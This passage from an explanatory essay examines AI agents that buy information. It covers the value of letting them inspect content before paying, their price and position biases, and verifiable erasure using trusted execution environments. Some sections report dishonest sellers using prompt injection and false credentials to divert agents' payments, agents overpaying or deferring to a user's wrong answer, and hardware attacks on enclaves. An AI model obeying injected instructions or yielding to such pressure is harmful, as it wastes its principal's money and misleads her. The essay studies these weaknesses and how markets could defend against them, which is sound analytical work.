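After the first purchases, the model writes a preliminary answer from the passages it has bought. Bobby and Michael then discuss whether the answer is good enough. Bobby wants to satisfy the client's curiosity, and this time Michael worries about confusing the client with irrelevant material. If they find a gap, they write one or more follow-up questions. Each goes through the whole process again, from tender to purchase.

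Suppose a principal asks whether a certain training method works on small models, and the agent buys a passage reporting that it works if there is enough data. The agent can now ask how much data is enough, which the principal might not have thought to ask because she didn't know that the amount of data mattered. Buyers often don't know which question to ask, and the first purchase helps them find it.

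The answers to follow-up questions may lead to more questions, so the questions form a tree with the principal's question at the root. The tree stops growing when the agent has no more questions, runs out of money or reaches a set depth. The agent then works back to the root, using the answers to each question's follow-ups to improve its preliminary answer to that question.

The model bases its follow-up questions only on the question and the current answer, so a passage it has declined can't lead to new ones. That would be a subtle way of using the passage without paying. Forgetting does create a little extra work, because if a seller offers the same passage again for a follow-up question, the agent has to read it as if for the first time. It may also reach a different decision, which is right if the passage fits the new question better.

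This design gives the buyer no reason to save money. The purchase prompt includes the remaining budget but doesn't mention that the same budget has to pay for follow-up questions. A careful human buyer would hold some money back if she expected the first answer to raise new questions.

The agent writes the final answer for the principal from the passages it bought. For the last revision, Rahaman and colleagues instruct the model not to use its general knowledge. This keeps declined passages out of the answer, but an instruction can't remove what the model learned in training. If the model already knew the answer, it might produce a good one whatever it had bought.

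### What inspection is worth

In an appendix, Rahaman and colleagues offer a theorem to show that inspection can't make a buyer worse off. F is how desirable an item looks to the buyer agent from the metadata alone, and G is how desirable it looks from the metadata and the content. U is the benefit of having the item, and *x* is 1 if the agent buys it and 0 if it doesn't. They assume that G is at least as large as F for every item, and conclude that the sum of *x* × G × U over all items is at least as large as it would be with F in place of G.

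This follows from the assumption, provided that U is never negative. But the assumption means that reading a text can never make it less desirable. In practice, a passage with a promising title often contains nothing useful, and finding this out is one of the main reasons to inspect it. The paper's own experiments are also evidence against the assumption. One of the models, Llama 2, chose to buy nothing slightly more often when it could read the passages than when it saw only the titles.

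Even if the assumption were true, the theorem wouldn't show that the buyer benefits. The purchases, *x*, are the same on both sides of the comparison, so the theorem shows only that a buyer who has read the items thinks more highly of them than one who buys them unread. It also leaves out prices.

A better argument lets the agent change its mind after reading. Let *v* be what an item is worth to the buyer, which the agent learns by inspection, and let *p* be the price. Without inspection, she buys if the average value E[*v*] is more than *p*, so she can expect to gain max(E[*v*] − *p*, 0). With inspection, the agent buys only when *v* itself is more than *p*. She gains *v* − *p* in those cases and nothing in the others, so her average gain is E[max(*v* − *p*, 0)]. This is never smaller:

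E[max(*v* − *p*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*v*] − *p*, 0)

A buyer who can't inspect information before purchase has to either buy every time or never buy. A buyer whose agent can inspect it always does at least as well as she would with either policy, because she makes the good purchases and avoids the bad ones.

Inspection works like a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a set price. Inspection is valuable only if it could change the buyer's decision. If every item were worth more than its price, or if every item were worth less, the buyer would gain nothing from inspecting.

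Suppose a report is worth 30 to the buyer with probability 0.3 and is otherwise worthless to her. Its average value is 9.

| Price | Can her agent inspect? | What she buys | Her average gain | The seller's average income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | No | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Yes | Only reports worth 30 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | No | Every report | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | Yes | Only reports worth 30 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

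At a price of 10, the buyer would not buy information worth 9 on average without inspecting it. Inspection makes a sale possible and benefits both sides, because she will pay 10 once her agent has found the information to be worth 30.

At a price of 8, the buyer would have bought the report without inspection. Inspection lets her avoid paying for worthless reports, which helps her at the seller's expense. Their combined gain is 9 with or without inspection, because an extra copy costs the seller nothing and she gets every valuable report either way. A seller with a fixed price can therefore have good reason to refuse inspection, even if he is certain the agent will forget the report.

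This loss is an average over all reports. The seller of a report worth 30 to the buyer receives 8 whether or not the agent inspects it. Only sellers whose reports are worthless to the buyer lose, because they no longer receive 8.

A seller who can change his price may be able to recover the loss. If he raises it from 8 to just under 30, the agent will still buy the valuable reports, and he will earn almost 9 on average. That is about the most he could get from a buyer who can't look, since she won't pay more than 9. A seller in the Information Bazaar can't do this because he can't adjust his price to demand.

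A new price doesn't always solve the problem, however. Suppose a report is worth 30 with probability 0.3, 10 with probability 0.3, and nothing otherwise. A buyer who can't inspect it would pay up to 12. If her agent can inspect it, the seller earns less than that on average, about 9 if he charges just under 30 or about 6 if he charges just under 10. At the higher price, the agent also declines reports worth 10, although supplying them would cost the seller nothing. Inspection can therefore keep some useful information from the buyer if the seller has to charge the same price for every report.

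The inequality assumes that reading costs nothing and that the agent judges the value correctly. If reading does cost money, inspection at a price of 10 is still worthwhile for the buyer as long as it costs her less than 6 per report, including the reports she declines.

Errors of judgement matter more, but the agent doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it recognises every valuable report but also buys half of the worthless ones, again at a price of 10. On average, the buyer gains 6 from the valuable reports and loses 3.5 on the worthless ones, for a net gain of 2.5. She would do worse than never buying only if the agent accepted more than about 86 percent of the worthless reports.

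## How well language-model buyers choose

Inspection helps a buyer only if her agent can recognise useful information when it reads it. In 2024, Rahaman and colleagues tested this on the Information Bazaar's 725 papers and 110 questions, using GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (70B), which are all now long out of date. Later studies have examined how newer models buy meals, household goods and financial data. None of those buyers could read information in full before paying for it, so these studies show how well models choose but not how much inspection helps them.

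### Paying twice for the same information

Llama 2 wrote each question in the Bazaar from a passage, called the gold passage. In the simplest test, Rahaman and colleagues offered a model two rewordings of the gold passage at the same price. A sensible buyer would take at most one, because the second adds nothing. GPT-4 and Llama 2 consistently did this, but GPT-3.5 did so only with debate prompting.

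The researchers then raised the price of one version, so that buying the more expensive one was also a mistake. GPT-4 still did well, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more errors. Debate prompting corrected most of GPT-3.5's errors and some of Llama 2's, though a hint in the debate prompt may have helped.

Some newer models still pay twice for the same thing. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, with real payments in a digital currency. In 108 cases a seller asked a model to pay again for something it had already bought, and the model paid in 52. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

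The scoring is a little hard on Sonnet. In one task, both agents had made the same twelve purchases when a seller demanded another $0.001 for a company filing. Sonnet paid and failed the test. Opus passed by buying the filing from a different seller for $0.010, which cost the client $0.009 more. Refusing is still a good policy if giving in encourages more such demands.

Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and list prices before each payment, which ordinary software can do without the model's judgement. But the software can't detect when two reports with different titles contain the same facts, so the agent still has to read both to find out.

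### Sensitivity to price

Rahaman and colleagues tested how models weigh price against quality by offering them the gold passage and two other relevant passages for each of 30 questions. The models could read all three texts. The price of the gold passage ranged from 0 to 80 credits, while the other two always cost 10 credits each.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 bought the gold passage when it was cheap and switched to the alternatives as its price rose. Llama 2 was most likely to buy it at a moderate price and tended to avoid it when it was very cheap. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 may have been treating price as a sign of quality. Judging quality by price can be reasonable for a buyer who hasn't inspected the goods, but Llama 2 had already read the passage.

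The test shows that the two GPT models respond to price, but it doesn't show whether they respond by the right amount, because they were not told what an answer was worth to the principal. A model that stops buying the gold passage at 40 credits may be saving her money or depriving her of an answer worth 200. In a real market, she would have to give her agent a budget and some idea of what an answer is worth to her.

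Other tests have an objectively correct choice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop that showed agents eight products at a time. In one test the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. When the discount was 1 percent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheapest product in more than 63 percent of trials and GPT-4o in 25 percent. GPT-4.1, a newer model, still missed a slightly cheaper product about 9 percent of the time. When one product had a customer rating 0.1 higher than the rest, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in about 15 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in almost 29 percent.

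The models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger. Missing a 1 percent discount costs a buyer very little, so these failure rates overstate how badly the agents would do in most purchases. They matter more to sellers, who can't count on winning a sale by being slightly cheaper or better.

### What inspection changed

Rahaman and colleagues repeated the price test with titles only. The table shows how much more or less often each model made each choice when it could read the passages than when it saw only the titles.

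| What the model bought | Llama 2 (70B) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the gold passage | +18.34 | +17.24 | +4.79 |
| The gold passage and at least one other | −13.06 | +1.38 | +3.83 |
| Only other passages | −6.65 | −14.75 | −3.45 |
| Nothing | +3.63 | −6.90 | −6.71 |

The unit of these figures is unclear. Rahaman and colleagues label them as percentage changes and write that GPT-4 bought the gold passage "17.24% more often". If they are changes in percentage points, each column should add up to zero, since the four rows cover every possible outcome. The columns add up to about 2.3, −3.0 and −1.5. Relative changes would come this close to zero in all three columns only by coincidence, so percentage points seem more likely, perhaps with some trials missing from one of the conditions.

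On that reading, inspection helped GPT-4 most. The share of trials in which it bought the gold passage, alone or with others, rose by almost 19 percentage points, compared with only about 5 for Llama 2. Most of Llama 2's apparent improvement came from no longer buying other passages alongside the gold one, which saved money but didn't often lead it to an answer it would otherwise have missed.

The test conditions were favourable for inspection. Llama 2 wrote each question to fit a passage, so that passage probably answered it more neatly than a real document answers a real person's question. Rahaman and colleagues then used a reranker to keep the questions that best matched their passages. A real principal may ask something that no seller can answer, or that needs facts from several reports.

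The test also doesn't measure how often a model buys something worthless. All three passages were relevant to the question, so even a bad choice usually gave the buyer some useful information. A stricter test would include questions for which every offer is useless.

### Did the answers get better?

To test the market as a whole, Rahaman and colleagues used agents running on Llama 2, partly because it was cheaper. They gave the agents budgets from 10 to 200 credits, compared the final answers in pairs, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. Larger budgets led to better answers, as one would hope, since an agent with more money can buy more passages and ask more follow-up questions.

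The researchers next compared agents that could read the passages before buying with agents that saw only titles. For the same spending, the agents that could read the passages generally gave better answers, and their advantage grew as spending rose. The title-only agents' answers stopped improving after about 50 credits.

The agents without inspection also lacked the reranker's shortlist, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from the reranker or from the large model. The reranker has to read the text too, so its contribution is still a benefit of inspection. But if it accounted for most of the improvement, the market operator could run a reranker for everyone and send buyer agents only the titles it picked. Sellers would then have to trust only the operator. Testing this would require a third group of agents that get the reranker's shortlist but see only titles.

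GPT-4 judged all these comparisons. Rahaman and colleagues prompted it to write a heated debate between two machine-learning professors marking exam answers, and to name a winner with no ties. They also gave it a "gold standard" answer, which they say can come from asking GPT-4 the question.

This is a poor way to judge an information market because it favours answers that repeat what is already widely known. If GPT-4 can answer a question from memory, a buyer with access to GPT-4 may not need to buy anything. If a passage contains information GPT-4 can't supply, an answer based on that passage will differ from the gold standard and may lose for that reason. In one of the printed debates, a professor argues for the winning answer because it is closer to the gold standard.

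Rahaman and colleagues checked the GPT-4 judge against two people, who assessed 50 comparisons without knowing which agent had written which answer. The two people agreed with GPT-4 about as often as they agreed with each other. This makes it less likely that GPT-4's verdicts were arbitrary, but the sample is small. If the true agreement rate were 70 percent, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 57 to 83 percent. The check also can't reveal a bias that the people and GPT-4 share, such as a preference for confident answers.

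In a separate comparison with a budget of 100 credits, agents running on GPT-4 gave the best answers, followed by those running on GPT-3.5 and then Llama 2. The ranking is plausible, but GPT-4 was also the judge and may have favoured its own writing. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they had no other judge of similar ability.

### The order of the options

A good buyer makes the same choice whatever order the offers come in. Rahaman and colleagues took three passages for each of ten questions and showed each set to the models in all six orders. Llama 2 favoured the last passage at the expense of the middle one, GPT-3.5 avoided the first, and GPT-4 was slightly biased against the last. Each model had only sixty trials, so the smaller effects could be due to chance.

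Larger studies have found order effects in newer models. Allouah and colleagues shuffled products on a page with two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. The researchers estimate that if Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often near the middle of the top row. A seller whose product moved up a row could roughly double the price without losing sales with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but could raise it by only about 17 percent with Gemini.

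Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the web page with a plain list of product data did much to reduce these biases. They can also change without warning. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom row.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers chose the first option in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 percent when they had little other information to guide the choice. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that most models favored the early positions in a list of 160 candidates, and that smaller models did so most strongly.

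In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models chose almost evenly across positions when the order was random, while people had a much stronger preference for early positions. A principal might therefore be more biased by position than her agent.

These differences may be partly due to how much the agent reads before it decides. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked ten recent models about invented people and places, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. The first page of search results always included one document that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer. The agents could search or open documents only three times in total.

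Putting the misleading document first made the agents more likely to give the wrong answer. In the nine models with a clear effect, the increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. When the researchers instead gave the agents the full text of all the evidence at the start, they detected an order effect in only one of the ten models.

This favors inspection, because a buyer agent in the Information Bazaar gets its three passages in full and at the same time. But the two conditions also differed in how much evidence the agents had and how the researchers arranged it, so reading everything may not fully explain the difference. The documents were also typically less than 20 words long, and an agent comparing three long reports may not weigh them as evenly.

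A simple precaution is to have two instances read the offers in opposite orders and buy only what both choose. This doubles the cost of reading and would reject some good offers when the instances disagree, so it makes most sense for expensive information.

### First offers and long lists

An agent that judges a list of offers fairly can still buy the first offer that arrives. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulated markets for restaurant meals and building contractors. Customers' agents searched for businesses, asked the businesses' agents about prices and services, and received proposals.

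The stronger models showed little bias towards any position in the search results, but every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it between 60 and 100 percent of the time depending on the model and the market. In the most balanced result, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors accepted the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents took the first acceptable proposal without really comparing it with the others. Sellers facing such buyers would therefore gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell.

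The Bazaar's design avoids this problem because the agent collects all the offers before the large model reads any of them. The market could impose the same rule on every buyer by releasing offers only after a fixed deadline.

Longer lists also led to worse purchases. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit, minus what they paid, fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't benefit from doing so.

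The agents did much better when the market started them with the three best matches. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then came close to the best possible result. This supports the Bazaar's use of a shortlist, but whoever draws up the list has a lot of power.

### Evidence against what the principal believes

A buyer benefits most from information that shows she is about to make a mistake. Xiao and Yu tested whether agents can find such information when the user has suggested a wrong answer. The suggestion reduced accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the same questions without a suggestion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were hardly affected.

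The models failed in different ways. The two GPT-5.6 models were far less likely to find any evidence against the suggestion, which implies that they searched for the wrong things. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found contrary evidence as often as before, but their accuracy fell by 15 and 21 points.

In an information market, the first kind of failure would happen before inspection begins. An agent that asks sellers for evidence that a drug works won't receive the trial in which the drug failed, so it can't judge that trial. A principal can reduce this risk by asking whether the drug works, without stating her own opinion. Instructing the agent to look for opposing evidence is less reliable. When Xiao and Yu tried such instructions, some agents opened more of the opposing documents but became less accurate.

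Agents can also persist with a bad line of inquiry, which matters when one purchase leads to follow-up questions. Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of ten unproductive searches. Qwen3-Next was then 63.5 percentage points less likely to switch to a productive approach than after a neutral history of the same length. The drop was 15 points for Opus 5, and smaller or absent in most of the other models.

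### Offers written to sway the agent

Sellers in the Information Bazaar never lied or adapted to the buyers. Their passages came from research papers whose authors had no reason to write for a buyer agent. Sellers in a real market would soon learn which kinds of text the agents buy.

Sellers wouldn't necessarily have to lie to influence AI buyers. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to AI shoppers, with instructions not to invent any features. The new wording raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the best one gained almost 24 points.

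A flattering description should help a seller less when the agent can check it against the content. But the seller can tailor the content to appeal to the agent. A report that repeats the terms of the question and states its conclusions firmly may sell better than a more careful one with the same facts.

Endorsements have a larger effect. Allouah and colleagues put an "Overall Pick" badge on random products. For a product that agents would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time, the badge raised the rate to about 20 percent with GPT-4.1, 24 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered the rate slightly. The agents were right to treat a platform's recommendation as evidence, but they could not check whether it was deserved.

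A source's name can have a similar influence. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) isolates this effect by swapping source names while keeping the content the same. A market could prevent this favouritism by hiding sellers' names from the agent during inspection, but the agent would then lose a useful clue about whether to believe claims it can't check from the text.

Bansal and colleagues tested deception by having some businesses add false credentials, invented popularity or alarming claims about competitors to their descriptions. Others tried prompt injection, in which text hidden in the content poses as instructions to the agent. For each tactic, the researchers measured how many of three possible payments the dishonest business received.

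Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, typically averaging less than one payment to the dishonest business, although the stronger form of prompt injection raised Gemini's average to 1.6 in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business when the buyer was GPT-4o or one of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The two small models were also particularly vulnerable to false credentials and claims of popularity.

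Tests of newer models show a similar divide between strong and weak ones. Chen and colleagues included 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, who might, for example, overcharge or deliver the wrong data. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26, while the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna passed two. Across the whole benchmark, nine of the 12 models fell for a seller's trap at least once, and agents accepted more than the listed price in 60 of 343 cases. However, these tasks mostly tested dishonest charges, so they don't show how well the newest models resist instructions hidden in what they read.

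That risk is greater when buyers can inspect information before purchase. An agent that sees only titles reads a few words from each seller, but one that inspects may read thousands, and any of that text could be an attempt to manipulate it. Erasure helps a little, because a declined offer can't influence what the agent does later. But it doesn't protect the purchase decision, and a passage that manipulates the agent into buying it will still be available to the agent when it writes its answer.

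A market can limit the damage from hidden instructions by restricting what the inspecting instance can do. If it can only answer "Buy" or "Pass", and separate software enforces the budget and the listed price, the instructions can cause a bad purchase but can't send money elsewhere. Reading each offer in its own instance would also stop one seller from discrediting the others. But an instance that sees only one offer can't detect that another contains the same facts for less, so separating the offers brings back the problem of paying twice for the same information.

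For important purchases, Bansal and colleagues favour having the agent assist a person who makes the final decision. That works for meals and contractors, but a person who reads information to decide whether to buy it can't forget it afterwards. She would have to decide from the agent's recommendation alone.

### When judging costs more than buying

The most capable models are the safest buyers, but they are expensive to run. Besides the tasks with simulated sellers, Chen and colleagues had the 12 models answer 76 financial research questions and let them buy live data. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the best answers, averaging 73.6 out of 100. For each question, its data cost less than a cent and its computing cost $2.20, over 300 times as much.

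At these prices, declining the data would have saved the buyer less than a cent per question, even if all of it had been worthless. The $2.20 covers the agent's work on the whole question, so reading a single item would cost much less. Still, it makes little sense to have a powerful model decide whether a web page is worth a tenth of a cent. Inspection is more useful for a report that costs $50. It is also more useful for cheap items if a small model can judge them well enough, though small models are the easiest to manipulate.

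The benchmark has some weaknesses. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which operates the service the models ran through, and they report only one run per model on each task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the 12 models tested, also graded the research answers, although the researchers reviewed every score by hand.

An agent can't value information without considering who will use it. In one example, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each paid $0.0075 for the same hourly price data. GLM's answer scored 87 out of 100, while Luna's scored zero because the prices it reported failed a required check. A perfect judge of the data would have recommended the purchase only to GLM.

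The value of information also depends on what the buyer already knows. In *Paying to Know*, Ventirozos and Shardlow (2026) propose markets in which shopping agents buy verified facts about products. They identify calibration as the hard part, since an agent should pay only for facts it doesn't already reliably know and can't work out itself.

Inspection lets the agent compare the text with its own knowledge before it pays. But once the text is in its context window, the model may find the content obvious and undervalue it. To check for this, a separate instance could answer the principal's question without seeing the text. If the text wouldn't improve that answer, the principal shouldn't pay for it.

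## Making the erasure verifiable, and what leaks in spite of it

Rahaman and colleagues could guarantee erasure in the Information Bazaar because one program ran the buyers, the sellers and the market. A real seller would send his document to a computer he has never seen, and would want evidence that a declined copy has been erased. Special hardware can provide fairly strong evidence of this. But even if the copy is erased, the buyer still learns whether her agent chose to buy the document, which may be most of what she needed to know.

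### Where a declined document can survive

| Place | How the document gets there |
| --- | --- |
| Context window | The text stays available to the instance until the instance ends or the program removes it. |
| Logs | The software records what the model reads and writes, often so that engineers can trace faults. |
| Caches | The server keeps partly processed text so that it needn't process the same text again. |
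| Long-term memory | The agent saves notes or summaries for later tasks. |
| Training data | The operator collects past sessions to train its next model. |
| Operator's own records | The operator makes backups, and its staff may keep samples to check for misuse. |

The operator, the company that runs the model, is often not the buyer, so a buyer can sincerely promise to delete a document that the operator keeps. Training a model on the document does the most lasting damage, because nobody can simply delete it from the model's weights.

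The seller can't check any of these places from outside, because they are on other people's machines and copying a file leaves no trace on the original. A buyer can show him an empty folder but can't prove that no other copy exists. Questioning the agent doesn't help either, since it may have no information about what the operator has saved. *Conditional Recall* notes that computational agents "could maintain hidden copies unless constrained by technology".

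The seller could plant a different invented detail in each copy and watch for it to appear elsewhere. This might catch a buyer who republishes the text, but not one who reads that a compound failed in a trial and quietly cancels her own trial.

### Inspection inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to run a program and keep its data out of reach of the machine's owner. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which program is running. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell versions for servers, and according to *TEE.fail* these can cover an entire virtual machine or graphics processor, which is enough to run a language model. *Conditional Recall* cites tests in which the protection slowed Nvidia's Hopper processors by no more than 7 percent.

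A sale could work like this:

1. The market publishes its inspection program and names the model it uses. The seller, or an expert he trusts, reads the code and confirms that it releases the document only if the buyer pays.
2. A host starts the program in a TEE. The processor calculates the program's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, a public one for encrypting messages to it and a private one for reading them.
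3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, the public key and the version of its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.
4. The seller's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published program. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.
5. The seller encrypts the document with the public key and sends it. The buyer sends her question, budget and payment in the same way.
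6. The model reads the document and answers "Buy" or "Pass".
7. If the answer is "Buy", the program gives the buyer the document and the seller his money. Otherwise it returns the payment, reports the refusal and destroys the document along with the private key.

The host may still have encrypted copies of the document on a disk, but nobody has to search for them, because destroying one key makes them all unreadable. If the published program never writes the document anywhere outside the TEE, the seller can rule out copies in logs, notes and training data by reading the code, so he doesn't need a separate promise about each.

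An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is free of mistakes. Nobody can read a model's weights as they would read code, so the program should reject any answer from the model other than "Buy" or "Pass". It should also take the same time for every inspection because, as Hanson noticed, a variable delay can carry a message.

A buyer could also restart the program and have it inspect the same document again with a different question. *Conditional Recall* discusses one-time programs, which run exactly once and then destroy their secrets. In theory quantum mechanics could enforce this, but practical versions need TEEs.

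### Agents that decide how much to disclose

In the Information Bazaar, the seller's agent hands over the whole passage. An inventor might prefer an agent that decides which details to reveal as it negotiates, but that agent has to judge whether revealing them is safe.

In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how models make this judgement. They studied the arrangement proposed by Stephenson and colleagues, which they call an NDAI zone. An inventor's agent and an investor's agent negotiate inside a TEE, and if they reach no deal, the program releases nothing and deletes the conversation.

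Bottazzi and Park had first tried the idea in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. They expected the models to form more alliances if they could negotiate in an NDAI zone, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones and exchanged fewer messages. They suspected that the models didn't recognise when it was safe to negotiate.

In the main experiment, ten models each acted as the seller's agent for ten inventions. A buyer's agent always sent the same request for full technical details. The researchers varied what the seller's agent knew about its surroundings and ran each combination five times, for 2,000 runs in total. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each reply from 0, for disclosing nothing, to 1, for disclosing every proprietary detail.

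The agent read either a warning that it had no TEE and its messages might leak, or a statement that it was in a TEE. In two other versions, it read that it was in a TEE and then had to call a tool to check the attestation, which passed in one and failed in the other. The researchers simulated all of this, running the models on ordinary servers and writing the tool's answers themselves.

| Seller's agent | Warned of no protection | Told of a TEE | Told of a TEE, check passes | Told of a TEE, check fails |
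| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of ten models | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

An unsupported claim of safety raised average disclosure by 47 percent. A passing check raised it by only another 5 percent, but the effect varied widely among the ten models, with seven disclosing more and three disclosing less. After a failed check, all ten disclosed less than they had when warned that they had no protection.

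Bottazzi and Park also calculated how much each model relied on a passing check compared with the bare claim. They divided the change due to the check by the sum of the absolute changes due to the check and the claim, so 1 means the model responded only to the check and 0 means it responded only to the claim. Grok 3 scored 0.97, GPT-5.2 about 0.09 and GPT-4o −0.81. The index doesn't reflect how large the changes are, so Grok 3 scored near the maximum even though it still withheld most of the invention.

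They conclude that models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the second is less certain because the versions with a check also told the agent that it must call the tool before replying. After a passing check, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had a median score of zero, so at least half of each model's replies disclosed nothing. These models may have become more suspicious, or they may have just reported the result of the check and waited for the buyer's next message.

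It also isn't obvious that a model should trust a passing check, because the model sees only the text in its context window, and whoever runs it could have written that text, as the researchers did here. An inventor should perhaps worry more that GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o gave away about 60 percent of the details after being warned that their messages might leak.

A simple solution is to have ordinary software, instead of the model, check the signature and start the seller's agent only if the check passes. The agent then needs only a plain instruction to disclose. Someone would still have to test whether agents follow it, and Bottazzi and Park note that in a real NDAI zone, outsiders couldn't see the replies to score them. Researchers might get around this by running the judge inside the TEE too and releasing only its scores.

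### What the hardware attacks mean for sellers

A seller who relies on a TEE has to trust the company that made the chip. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) concedes that the technology is "not unconditionally secure" and depends on Intel's or AMD's hardware, firmware and handling of keys. It still recommends TEEs for protecting academic integrity, where a cheat may have less to gain than someone stealing a valuable trade secret.

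Some of the attacks published in 2025 and 2026 require physical access. In TEE.fail, SecurityWeek reported, researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and extracted secret keys, including those that sign attestations. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller device to discard data on its way to memory. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because the memory's encryption doesn't show whether the data is current. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the device costs under $200 and there is no simple software patch. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't meant to stop attackers with physical access.

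Other attacks need only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a dishonest cloud host could read protected memory and forge attestations on AMD servers. AMD has issued firmware updates, and a seller's software can refuse a chip that reports an old version. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that on the first generation of chips with AMD's current design, an attacker can use outdated firmware to extract the secret used to derive the chip's signing keys. An outdated chip can then pass as updated, so a careful seller would have to reject that whole generation.

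Forged attestations are the worst case for a seller, because his software accepts them and sends the document to a machine that doesn't protect it. Even a genuine attestation can mislead him. It shows which software a machine is running, but not that the client is connected to that machine. An attacker can let the client check an honest server and then divert its data to a compromised one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*.

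These results are a reason not to let the buyer hold the machine, since she has the most to gain from opening it. A cloud company with no interest in the document is a safer host, though the seller then relies partly on its honesty, as he would without a TEE. The TEE still helps him, because the host would have to attack its own hardware to get the document, whereas without one the document could leak just because someone forgot to switch off a log.

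Even a cheap document can be at risk, because a device that nobody would build to steal one $50 report could steal every report that passes through the machine. Stephenson and colleagues use a bargaining model to calculate a security threshold, the value up to which an inventor can safely disclose everything. A market that handles thousands of reports on one machine should probably compare that threshold with the reports' total value.

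A TEE requires less trust than a non-disclosure agreement in one respect. It has to resist attack only until the program erases the document, whereas the agreement has to restrain the buyer for as long as the information is valuable. A document erased today should be safe from an attack published next year, unless someone already knew of the attack and used it before the erasure.

### Proofs and go-betweens

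A seller may also be able to prove something about his information without sending it. In a zero-knowledge proof, one person convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. A colour-blind man doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. A woman who can see the colours tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same, she would have to guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers convince him that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

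With more elaborate mathematics, a seller of price data could prove that his file has a million records, that an exchange signed every one and that none is more than a month old. A programmer could prove that a secret algorithm answers 95 percent of a public test correctly. The content never leaves the seller, so nobody has to erase it, and the buyer needn't trust a chip.

The method works only for properties that someone can write down as an exact calculation, and there is no formula for whether a market report contains an insight the buyer has missed. A proof also covers only the file itself, so it can show that the exchange signed the prices but not that the prices are right. Sometimes the statement being proved also gives away the secret. In the earlier example of the two options, a proof that the message would change the buyer's mind would tell her that it is "B".

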